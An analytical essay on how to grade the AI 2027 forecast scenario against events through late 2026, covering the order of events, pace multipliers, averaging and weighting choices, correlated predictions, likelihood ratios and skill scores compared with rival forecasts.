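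FutureSearch's other parallels come from politics. In February 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it refused to do certain things for the Pentagon. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and a judge later blocked the designation. The Pentagon also threatened to make Anthropic remove safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry. FutureSearch compares these events with the scenario's May 2027, when people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions, and its August 2027 chapter, which includes a plan to use the same law.

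The resemblance is loose. In the scenario, officials consider using the law to take datacenters from OpenBrain's rivals and give them to OpenBrain, which is on good terms with the White House. Alexander's summary suggests that the government will get involved after seeing what AI can do in cyberwarfare, but the government was already in open conflict with Anthropic two months before the company announced Mythos. This reversal counts against the idea that cyberwarfare capabilities lead the government to get involved, although Alexander had hedged it with "potentially". The early Pentagon contract is much weaker evidence, because the scenario doesn't make the contract depend on a company's valuation.

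These examples also show why a grader should check the order of events. FutureSearch found matches in chapters from late 2025 to August 2027, and most dramatic AI news will resemble something in that much text. Real events are less likely to match the scenario by chance if they must also occur in the same order.

### China and the lead among American companies

In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", China's leader commits fully to the AI race. The government makes companies share their research, builds a huge datacenter at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends more than 80% of the country's new AI chips there. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* concluded that "China Wakes Up" had not happened by August 2026.

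The same chapter was much better on China's position. The update said that the chapter's figure of 12% of the world's AI computing power for China still seemed reasonable, and that its six-month gap behind the best American models was basically right. A composite of many benchmarks put the gap at about four months, but that would have meant a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by August. There didn't seem to be one, so the real gap was probably longer. Since China was about as far behind as predicted, the scenario's error was in how China's leaders would respond, which it treats as following from the country's technical position.

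FutureSearch takes China's absence as a reason to expect it to play a smaller part in later events, but notes that its activities may be unknown. Chinese companies could share research without outsiders noticing, but a record-breaking datacenter would be hard to hide. The missing step also affects the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027. Chinese spies could steal a model without nationalisation, but in the story the Chinese company DeepCent uses the stolen model in the new datacenter.

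The other structural error is the size of the top American company's lead. The scenario assumed three to nine months, but AI Futures Project put the lead at zero to two months. A lead isn't an event, so it isn't included in the count of pairs, and a scenario could get this assumption wrong and still score a perfect tau.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's rivals don't approach its January 2027 coding AI until July, and by autumn a single committee can decide whether to slow down. If the real lead is two months at most, the story changes, because several companies will have superhuman coders almost together and a company that pauses for a season will fall behind. Some evidence points to a larger lead in hacking. In April 2026 Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, estimated that competitors would need six to eighteen months to develop abilities like those of Mythos, though he was judging his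 own company's advantage, and only in one skill.

### Did the risks come before the capabilities?

The creator of the independent tracker of 53 predictions draws a broader conclusion from Mythos. He thinks the scenario's capability predictions are mostly late while those about safety, security and government are on time or early, so risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. His main examples of late predictions are those about SWE-bench scores and computing power. His main examples of on-time or early ones are those about the software flaws Mythos found and the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies.

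Mythos is a poor example of this. Finding thousands of flaws that experts had missed for decades is itself a capability that is hard to achieve. Anthropic's red team says it emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which is also how the scenario explains Agent-1's hacking. The capability produced the risk, as expected. The risk appears to have come first only because the tracker compares an April 2026 model with a benchmark target for mid-2025.

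The Pentagon example also fails, because a contract signed in July 2025 was not a danger created by advanced AI, and the later dispute was about what Anthropic would allow. Some security predictions are also running late. In the scenario, OpenBrain can keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by mid-2026, but the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level of security, because they could not yet withstand their own AI agents.

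AI 2027 does better on a narrower claim, that Agent-2 is both a dangerous hacker and a research assistant that triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Mythos had something like that hacking ability in the spring of 2026, when the AI 2027 team's estimates of research uplift were far below a threefold speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's findings that by the autumn AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. AI 2027 equates a fourfold speed-up in algorithmic progress with roughly a doubling of overall progress, so 1.7 is close to Agent-2's level. On these figures, the hacking ability came about half a year before the research speed-up, and both came earlier than in the scenario.

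The evidence for the AI R&D speed-up at Anthropic is thin. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If the speed-up is real, though, the tracker's contrast between early risks and late capabilities had largely disappeared by November.

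### "Just off on timing"

The order of events matters more than their dates to someone preparing for them. A person in 1750 who knew which industries machines would transform first, and what would follow, could have planned better than someone who knew only the decade. A software company that expected AI to become dangerous at hacking before it became superhuman at coding would have known to fix security flaws in its products early. This plan would make sense whether the two events came in 2026 and 2027 or in 2029 and 2032.

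Dates also depend on things that have little to do with the scenario's main argument, such as a chip shortage or a lawsuit. The State of AI Report finds that its misses had more to do with timing than with direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It marked the prediction as a miss in 2024, but spending later passed that amount.

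But forecasters can use the same argument to excuse any failure. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock calls it the "just off on timing" defence. An expert who predicted that Quebec would leave Canada within five years can say after five years that it still will. Nothing can refute this unless the expert names a date after which they would accept they were wrong. Tetlock's experts used such defences mainly when they had been wrong, and those who had been right seldom asked whether they had been lucky with the timing. The defence is sometimes true, but an expert's use of it does not show that it is true in a given case.

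The State of AI Report's rule is that a forecast must be able to be wrong on time, which rules out this defence. The rule matters even more for AI 2027 because governments and companies would respond very differently to a superhuman coder in 2027 than to one in 2040. Most people who disagree with the scenario accept that AI will automate coding eventually, so if the date doesn't count, AI 2027 makes the same prediction as many of its critics.

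Correct order alone does not answer this objection. Tau depends only on the order of pairs of events, so it stays the same if the scenario stalls and no further events happen.

### When "right but late" is a success

I would count a late event as a real success only if it falls within a window stated in advance, it keeps its place in the sequence, and somebody credible had predicted otherwise.

The window should be defined as a minimum speed, because a steady slowdown delays later events by more months than earlier ones. Half the scenario's speed seems a reasonable limit, which would make February 2029 the deadline for the superhuman coder. AI 2027 allows for events after 2026 to happen up to five times slower than depicted, but that is too loose to serve as a test, because the nine-month takeoff could then last almost four years.

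To judge the order of events, a grader should list the important pairs of events beforehand and choose those in which one event is supposed to lead to the other. That would include automated coding before automated research, but not a $500 billion valuation before a superhuman coder.

AI 2027 should get credit only for predictions that set it apart from rival forecasts. FutureSearch's forecast, with a median of 2031, is a good comparison. A superhuman coder in late 2028 would be more than a year and a half late for AI 2027 but at least two years early for FutureSearch, so AI 2027 would deserve credit for being closer. If the coder arrived in 2031, AI 2027 would deserve no credit for the date, even if every earlier event had happened in order. China's role can be used to test the sequence itself, because FutureSearch now expects China to play a smaller part. If it emerged, even in 2028, that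 China had stolen a leading American model before any company had a superhuman coder, that would favour the scenario.

Few of the late events so far meet all three conditions. In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* declared the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated", about a month behind schedule, but nobody had set a window beforehand, and most forecasters already expected AI agents to improve steadily. China's nationalisation of AI research could still qualify, since at half the scenario's speed it would have until about August 2027. The flaw-finding AI has already arrived before it, contrary to the scenario, but neither event was supposed to cause the other. Nationalisation does need to come before the theft of an American model, which, as far as is publicly known, hasn't happened either.

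## Combining hits and misses into one verdict

The scenario's early chapters cover AI capabilities, investment, revenue, and public and government reactions. A pace multiplier puts test scores, dollars and survey results on a single scale so a grader can average them, but the grader still has to decide how to weight them. In February 2026, AI Futures Project reported that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed, but other averages of the same results went as high as 84%.

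The averaging method matters because forecasters use the average to predict dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) listed the 65% figure among his reasons for expecting the automated coder sooner than he had before. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. It would take almost 40 months at 58% of that speed and a little over 27 at 84%, so the averaging method alone can move the date by about a year.

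### Averaging by category or by prediction

The AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. Averaging them individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred to average within categories first and then across them, which gave 58 to 66%. It considers computing power less central than other areas because most of its uncertainty about timelines is about how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce, and graders can measure capability directly.

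A rough reconstruction shows the effect. The SWE-bench multiplier comes from the published scores, and the time-horizon multiplier is halfway between the results for the two competing curves. AI Futures Project described computing power only as "mostly on pace", so the 0.90 multiplier is an assumption.

| Category | Pace multiplier | Predictions | Weight by category | Weight by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
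| SWE-bench | 0.19 | 1 | 20% | 7% |
| Time horizon | 0.85 | 2 | 20% | 14% |
| Revenue and valuation | 0.80 | 2 | 20% | 14% |
| Research uplift | 0.17 | 2 | 20% | 14% |
| Computing power | 0.90 (assumed) | 7 | 20% | 50% |

The average is 58% if each category has equal weight and 72% if each prediction does. The reconstruction has 14 predictions instead of 15, but the gap between the two averages is close to the one AI Futures Project reported. Lowering the assumed figure for computing power from 0.90 to 0.80 would reduce the category average by two points and the prediction average by five.

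The median depends even more on computing power. If seven of 15 multipliers are equal, the median equals their shared value unless the other eight are all higher or all lower. The 84% median is therefore probably close to the typical result for computing power, and we can learn little from it about the rest. AI Futures Project was right not to lead with the median, and self-interest doesn't explain the choice, since its preferred method gave its forecast a lower score.

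A grader who has settled the weights can still choose between several kinds of average:

| Average | Five categories | 14 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58% | 72% |
| Median | 80% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 46% | 61% |
| Harmonic mean | 34% | 46% |

The harmonic mean averages waiting times instead of speeds. At a pace of 0.17, an event takes almost six times as long as in the scenario, and one or two delays of that size pull the harmonic mean down sharply. The geometric mean treats twice as fast and half as fast as equal and opposite errors, so paces of 2 and 0.5 average to 1, whereas the arithmetic mean gives 1.25.

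The best of these averages depends on how the ingredients of AI progress combine. If plentiful computing power can make up for slow progress elsewhere, the arithmetic mean is reasonable. If a superhuman coder needs every ingredient, the slowest ones will delay it, and the harmonic mean is better. But both the geometric and the harmonic mean drop to zero if any one measure makes no progress, which happened in the next grading.

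### From 65% to 75%

In August 2026 AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging, and used 75% as its working figure. It also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 from its list. It didn't grade the computing budget of DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story, because it had too little data. It graded public and internal uplift separately, whereas in February it had used one estimate for both.

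The worst result in August was for public salience, meaning how much AI is on people's minds. The survey the project had chosen to measure it showed no progress, and the project called this its biggest predictive error. The authors also wondered whether they had chosen the wrong measure, because AI seemed much more salient to them than a year earlier.

They may be right about the survey. People can talk about AI far more than before and still not name it when a pollster asks about the country's problems. But the authors' impression is weak evidence, since people who work on AI hear about it constantly. If they switched to a survey that showed a rise, they would be choosing the measure after seeing the results. It was better to keep the bad grade and state their doubt, as they did.

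The reconstruction shows roughly how much changing the list could matter. Valuations were back on trend by the spring. If valuation is therefore scored as 1 and revenue stays at about 1.16, their category rises from 0.80 to 1.08.

| Change, each added to the ones above | Category average |
|---|---|
| February values | 58% |
| Revenue and valuation rise to 1.08 | 64% |
| SWE-bench leaves the list | 75% |
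| Public salience joins the list at 0 | 60% |

The better financial results add about six points. Dropping SWE-bench adds another 11, although nothing about AI has changed, and including salience subtracts 15. The third row matches the project's 75% only by coincidence, because the project used a different list. But changing the list affects the score more than the financial news does, so a change of list alone could account for a ten-point rise.

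The project had good reasons to drop the old predictions. A benchmark target for mid-2025 helps measure how fast AI was moving then, and a grader who wants the current speed needs newer measures. The project also dropped predictions about computing that had mostly done well, so it did not simply remove its failures. Dropping old predictions is harder to justify in a verdict on the scenario's whole record, because the SWE-bench prediction was one of its worst results and is still wrong.

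Some of the rise was surely real. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was earning over $500 million a year at the start of September 2025 and over $2.5 billion by early February 2026. In April, Kokotajlo wrote that coding agents had progressed faster over the previous three to five months than he and Lifland had expected.

If the two headline figures did measure the same things, they would imply a larger speed-up than the ten-point difference suggests, because each is an average since April 2025. A pace of 65% over the nine months to the end of 2025 covers about 5.9 months of the story, and a pace of 75% over the 16 months to August 2026 covers 12 months of it. The last seven months would then account for about 6.1 months of the story, a pace of about 88%. The August range of 70% to 90% would put the pace over those seven months anywhere from 76% to 122%.

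Economists who track consumer prices face the same problem when goods disappear from shops. They first compare the prices of goods available in both periods, then add new ones. AI Futures Project could likewise publish one August figure for the predictions it graded both times and another for the new list. The difference between 65% and the first figure would be due to AI progress and better estimates, and the difference between the two August figures would be due to the change in the list.

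### Seven predictions about the same datacenters

Predictions that share a cause tend to succeed or fail together. In the late-2025 chapter of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has trained its latest public model with 10^27 operations, and its new datacenters will allow a training run of 10^28. If builders finish the datacenters a year late, the predictions about capacity, the next model's size and the company's total computing power all fail. A grader would then record three misses for one mistake about the datacenters' completion date.

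A standard formula gives the number of independent predictions that would carry the same information as n related ones:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

| Correlation between errors | What seven predictions are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
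| 0.8 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.8, seven computing predictions provide little more evidence than one, so a category average gives them about the right weight. AI Futures Project didn't use this argument, but it supports the project's method better than the argument that computing power is less central, because how central it is depends on what the reader wants to know.

The correlation between the seven predictions can't be 1, though. AI Futures Project guesses that the largest training run hardly grew while other kinds of computing growth kept pace. Companies apparently used their new chips for something other than one enormous run. If the correlation is nearer 0.2, counting the seven predictions as one discards about two-thirds of the evidence they provide.

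Categories can also be related. Investors value a company partly by its revenue, so revenue and valuation tend to rise together. An investment boom pushes up valuations and also pays for computing power, so a grader who put valuation and computing power in separate categories could still count the boom twice.

When measures that should be related disagree, the gap is informative. A reader of AI Futures Project's February grading was surprised that uplift had done so badly while time horizons were roughly on schedule, since AIs that complete longer coding tasks should also save programmers more time. The overestimated starting point explains part of the gap. Long, self-contained test tasks may also overstate how much AI helps with ordinary work. If so, the scenario's reliance on time horizons to date the superhuman coder is a bigger problem than the low grade for uplift. Averaging the two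 measures would suggest moderate progress and hide the disagreement.

### Claims that never enter the average

A pace multiplier can be calculated only for claims with a number and a date, so the average leaves out all others. A public scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible, has the same problem. Two years after the essay, the scorecard rated three of eight predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as open or too early to grade. The three on-track predictions concern computing growth, investment and AI's performance on knowledge work. The scorecard's creator admits that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, which favours numerical claims over strategic ones that may matter more.

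AI 2027's average has the same bias. The project discusses China separately from its numerical grades, so the August figure would have been the same if China had nationalised its AI research on time. In the February grading, the project likewise used its comments on the text to note the unexpectedly small lead among American companies.

Claims about whether AI systems share human goals are even harder to include in an overall verdict. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of AI Futures Project's grading pointed out that nobody can check the statement "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong. The commenter hoped that research into the inner workings of AI models would eventually produce a measure as easy to grade as a SWE-bench score. Until then, the scenario's grade depends mostly on sales figures, chips and coding tests, even though the scenario is about AIs that turn against their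 makers.

A review without numbers can cover more of the scenario, but its examples may be selective. FutureSearch wrote that a story is hard to evaluate because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they came. Its search for parallels covered politics and hacking, which the February average had left out, but it favoured the hits. It would be fairer to pick passages from the scenario at random, including dull ones, and report what happened in each case.

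### Should research uplift count most?

Steve Newman, the blogger who discussed the low grade for uplift, argued that this grade should outweigh the others in the verdict. He thinks uplift, meaning AI's speed-up of AI research, is the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and datacenter construction, which aren't directly related to what AI can do in the real world. The chapters on 2027 support his view of uplift's importance, because the whole takeoff depends on it.

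An earlier AI forecast, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, estimated when companies could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. According to Scott Alexander's later review, which a commenter on AI Futures Project's grading quoted, Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computation, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at the assumed rate and 243 times as efficient at the true one. A grader would have marked two of the three inputs as hits, but the error in the third was enough to make the forecast date wrong.

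Kokotajlo replied to Newman that the companies' revenue had kept growing and now exceeded the scenario's figure, and that revenue is directly related to real-world capabilities. Revenue is harder to fake than a survey answer, because customers stop paying for tools that don't work. Newman accepted that the revenue was extraordinary for such a young technology, but thought it was still very low for systems as capable as the benchmarks implied. This fits his view that businesses find AI hard to put to use.

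Revenue addresses Newman's complaint that the grading ignores the real world, but it doesn't replace uplift, because a company can earn a great deal from customer service and office work without speeding up its own research. AI Futures Project warns that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Its updated forecasting model uses uplift, revenue and time horizon to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, and gives uplift the most weight. AI Futures Project therefore agrees with Newman about what is relevant, at least when forecasting.

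Nobody knows how large the uplift is. In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He treated a speedup of 1.04 times, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and Anthropic's staff had given an average of 4 times. The commenter who was surprised by the low grade for uplift noted that individual answers in an earlier Anthropic survey ranged from 30% to 700% faster. All these figures are for coding, not for research as a whole.

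The verdict also depends on the disputed starting point for uplift. If Kokotajlo is right that uplift has risen about as steeply as predicted, its multiplier is about 1 instead of 0.17. The next table applies both multipliers to the February values and divides the remaining weight equally among the other four categories.

| Weight on uplift | Verdict if uplift scores 0.17 | Verdict if uplift scores 1 |
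|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the category average | 58% | 75% |
| 40% | 48% | 81% |
| 70% | 32% | 91% |

The more weight a grader gives to uplift, the more the verdict depends on one disputed estimate. With a 70% weight, which seems close to what Newman has in mind, events are moving either at a third of the scenario's speed or almost on schedule, depending on the estimate. The verdict would also have changed from very bad in February to very good in November, when Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI-driven acceleration was ahead of the scenario. Much of that change would have come from better information about the companies.

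### One index, a profile or weights by relevance

A single index is easy to remember and to use in a forecast, but it is also easy to produce without much thought. One reader of the February post published an estimate by the AI model GPT-5.4 Pro, which put the pace in mid-March at 70%, with a range of 60 to 80%. Another said he would have guessed 75 to 80%. Both are close to the project's figures, but the model started from the published 65% and adjusted it for recent news. Neither estimate used a fixed list of predictions or stated weights, so the agreement among these numbers adds little confidence.

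A profile reports each area separately:

| Area | Result | Role in the 2027 chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmarks | Far behind in 2025 | Small |
| Time horizon | On schedule or about a third slower, depending on the curve | Helps to date the superhuman coder |
| Research uplift | Far behind in February 2026, possibly ahead by November | Sets the speed of the takeoff |
| Revenue | Ahead | Pays for computing power and reflects usefulness |
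| Valuation | Behind in 2025, about on trend in spring 2026 | Shows whether investors will fund the next datacenters |
| Computing power | Mostly on pace, but the largest training run is uncertain | Limits how many experiments and AI copies a company can run |
| Public salience | No rise in the chosen survey | Affects the pressure on governments |
| China | No nationalisation as of August 2026 | Drives the race and the theft of Agent-2 |

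The profile also allows comparisons with other forecasters that a single percentage would not. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which people forecast AI's progress during 2025. The median forecast for the year-end SWE-bench Verified score was 88%, and the actual score was 81%. Respondents also overestimated how prominent AI would become with the public, and they expected about half the revenue that the leading companies went on to earn. AI 2027 overestimated both the benchmark score and AI's prominence too, so those misses were common among people who follow AI closely and don't point to a flaw peculiar to the scenario. Its revenue forecast was much more accurate than the survey's.

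Most readers want to know whether to expect the events of 2027 and roughly when. Answering that from a profile requires giving some areas more weight than others, and the right weights depend on the reader's purpose. Someone forecasting the superhuman coder should rely mostly on time horizon and uplift, and could ignore salience. Someone who wants to know whether governments will step in should rely mostly on salience and give little weight to the other two. Someone judging the authors' general skill has no reason to favour either group and should weight the predictions by how independent they are.

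Weighting predictions by relevance gives a grader more room to reach a preferred answer, because every weight is a judgment and the results for 2025 and most of 2026 are already known. A grader could lower the scenario's score by emphasising uplift as it stood in February, or raise it by emphasising revenue. A grader can still publish the weights for the 2027 chapters before the results are known. The grader should publish with them a rule for removing old predictions and state whether uplift will be measured from the original or the corrected starting point, since that choice alone can move an equally weighted average by 17 points.

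## How much evidence an expected success provides

A grade of the early chapters, however weighted, measures only how closely 2025 and 2026 matched the scenario. How much a close match should raise confidence in the takeoff depends on what people with other views predicted for the same two years. If people who expect no takeoff also predicted better coding agents and larger datacenters, the arrival of both gives little reason to prefer either view.

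### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, uses it like this:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

As an illustration, suppose a reader gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance, so the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The reader also thinks AI 2027's early chapters had a 70% chance of broadly coming true if a fast takeoff is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. If the chapters come true, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, which raises the odds to 0.29 and the probability of a fast takeoff to about 23%. An observation five times as likely with a fast takeoff as without one would instead raise the odds to 1.25 and the probability to about 56%.

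However surprising a successful prediction is, it supports a fast takeoff only to the extent that it was more likely under a fast takeoff than otherwise. If the early chapters had a 7% chance of coming true under a fast takeoff and a 6% chance otherwise, their success would be very surprising, but it would raise a reader's probability of a fast takeoff only from 20% to 23%.

A failure should also change the reader's estimate. In the first example, the chapters had a 30% chance of failing under a fast takeoff and a 40% chance otherwise, so a failure would lower the reader's estimate of a fast takeoff from 20% to about 16%. A reader who plans to grow more confident after a success but to explain away a failure is making a mistake, because the estimates after each result, weighted by the chance of that result, have to average 20%.

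Even many predictions of the same kind provide only modest evidence. Suppose the scenario made 20 independent predictions, each with a 70% chance of coming true under a fast takeoff and a 60% chance otherwise, and 14 came true. That is the number expected under a fast takeoff, but it would raise the reader's probability of one only from 20% to 28%. Predictions with a shared cause, such as those about the same datacenters, would raise it less.

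### What the rivals expected

The best-known rival view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* came out in the same month as AI 2027. They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In November 2025 they and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who helped write AI 2027, published a list of points on which they agree, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk. The list grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where people from both sides looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

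The essay distinguishes the periods before and after "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as the best humans, and does almost everything faster and more cheaply. Both sides think AI will mostly be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect AI research to speed up, but not dramatically, because automating one part of it will make another part the bottleneck. They think a single AI system could beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, including SWE-bench. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

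Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with AI 2027 about what a high benchmark score means. They think superhuman results on SWE-bench wouldn't show that AI can replace software engineers, and they expect humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 accepts a gap between test scores and usefulness but considers it smaller. It treats some tests, such as RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

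The essay is weaker evidence than it may seem of what the two sides expected in April 2025. By November both had seen most of the year, and the AI 2027 team was describing what it then thought most likely, with median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The scenario moves faster, so it differs more from Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But even AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which attacks that view directly, mostly disputes what will happen once AI is far more advanced, such as how quickly companies will adopt it and whether people can control it without giving it human values. The disputed claim that is easiest to test early is that AI progress has strict speed limits.

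Steve Newman drew this conclusion on his blog Second Thoughts, writing that the explosive view of AI and the view that its effects will be more complicated "do not diverge in their predictions until the advent of 'strong AGI'". Lifland objected in the comments that, taken literally, this would mean nobody could get evidence favoring one view over the other before strong AGI, although much of Newman's own post tried to find some. Lifland expects plenty of evidence before then, but worries that people won't change their minds because the evidence will need careful interpretation and may include no "obvious smoking guns". Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and changed the sentence to say that the views do not diverge "much", adding that even this change might not go far enough.

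Lifland is right that small differences can add up, but the example of the 20 predictions shows how slowly they do so. The same problem arises outside AI. The main scenarios in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of the world economy, also differ little in their first decades. Looking for the few predictions on which the two sides differ a lot would settle the argument faster than waiting for more like those about 2025.

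### Skill beyond a baseline

An early success can also raise confidence in the forecasters, whatever it says about takeoff. For that purpose a grader needs to measure skill, which is accuracy beyond what a simple baseline would have achieved. For a numerical forecast,

Skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse forecast has a negative skill. The simplest baseline assumes that nothing will change. The next table applies this baseline to forecasts for 2025 from AI Digest's survey of 421 respondents, which Epoch AI analysed.

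| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Actual | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
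| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The skill score depends heavily on the starting value. The organisers first gave respondents a SWE-bench score of 55% and raised it several weeks later, after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Measured from 55%, the skill is 0.73 instead of 0.23. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, an interim report on the survey, the organisers also didn't know that a US government institute had already measured a Cybench score of 45%. If respondents had predicted the same rise from 45%, they would have forecast 72%, so the outdated starting value could explain half of their 20-point miss.

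AI 2027 does badly on the same test for SWE-bench. By AI Futures Project's count, its forecast for mid-2025 was wrong by 10.5 points. An assumption of no change would have been wrong by only 2.5 points, which gives AI 2027 a skill of −3.2. That baseline was unusually hard to beat, because five months is a short time for a test score to move. Still, the result shows that a forecast can get the direction right and be less accurate than assuming no change.

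AI 2027's revenue forecast for the leading company was about 10% too low, while the survey's median forecast for three companies was 47% too low. Part of this advantage came from newer data, because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But the scenario's forecast also showed skill, since Epoch AI calculates that respondents who started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

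The survey also shows that an accurate one-year forecast reveals little about a person's longer-term views. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. The first group forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the second group's slight advantage was not statistically significant. Some people with later dates expect scores to rise just as fast but think the scores mean less. Most respondents were worried about AI and expected it to advance quickly, so the comparison leaves out the strongest sceptics.

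*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares a wider range of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on political questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

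Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In August 2025 Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI had passed that by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, although it predicted revenue of $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

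How good AI 2027's record looks depends heavily on the comparison group. It looks excellent beside that of superforecasters, but the AI Digest respondents predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, about a year ahead. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare, and most were about tests or revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted the same.

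Todd attributes his own errors to not knowing, in early 2025, whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, so he often forecast something halfway between. AI stayed on the faster trend. This matters for takeoff because a forecaster could have beaten the superforecasters just by extending that trend, without believing that AI would start to speed up its own development.

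It therefore helps to separate two kinds of sceptic. Suppose a reader starts with the probabilities in the second column below (again illustrative) and then sees the early chapters broadly come true.

| View | Before | Chance of early success | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, then a fast takeoff | 20% | 70% | 33% |
| Fast progress without a fast takeoff | 40% | 60% | 57% |
| Slow progress | 40% | 10% | 10% |

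The probability of a fast takeoff rises from 20% to 33%, much more than in the first example, because the early success has almost ruled out slow progress. But fast progress without a takeoff gains the most probability. Someone who never took slow progress seriously should hardly change their estimate. Two readers can therefore reason correctly from the same success and change their estimates by very different amounts.

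One forecast in the joint essay already looks much too cautious. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Todd reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. This doesn't cover all of science, since mathematics needs no laboratory. A shared error can still favour the side that was less sure, and the AI 2027 team wrote that they agreed "only barely" with the essay's slow picture of 2029. If they had given such discoveries a 30% chance by now and Narayanan and Kapoor had given them 10%, the likelihood ratio would be 3 in the AI 2027 team's favour. Neither side recorded such probabilities, so the real ratio is unknown.

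### Choosing indicators in advance

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to find informative questions before the events happen. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person gave a probability, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. The interviewers arranged these events by date, with a revised probability after each, to form a "conditional tree". The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

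From these estimates the researchers calculated each question's value of information, the amount of uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write it as

VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here p is the current probability of the outcome that matters, q is the chance that the indicator event happens, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the outcome after the event happens or fails to happen. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 for a probability of 50% and 0 for certainty:

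H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

McCaslin and colleagues divide the VOI by H(p), which gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer should remove. Likelihood ratios don't show this because they ignore how likely the indicator is to happen. Starting again from a 20% chance of a fast takeoff:

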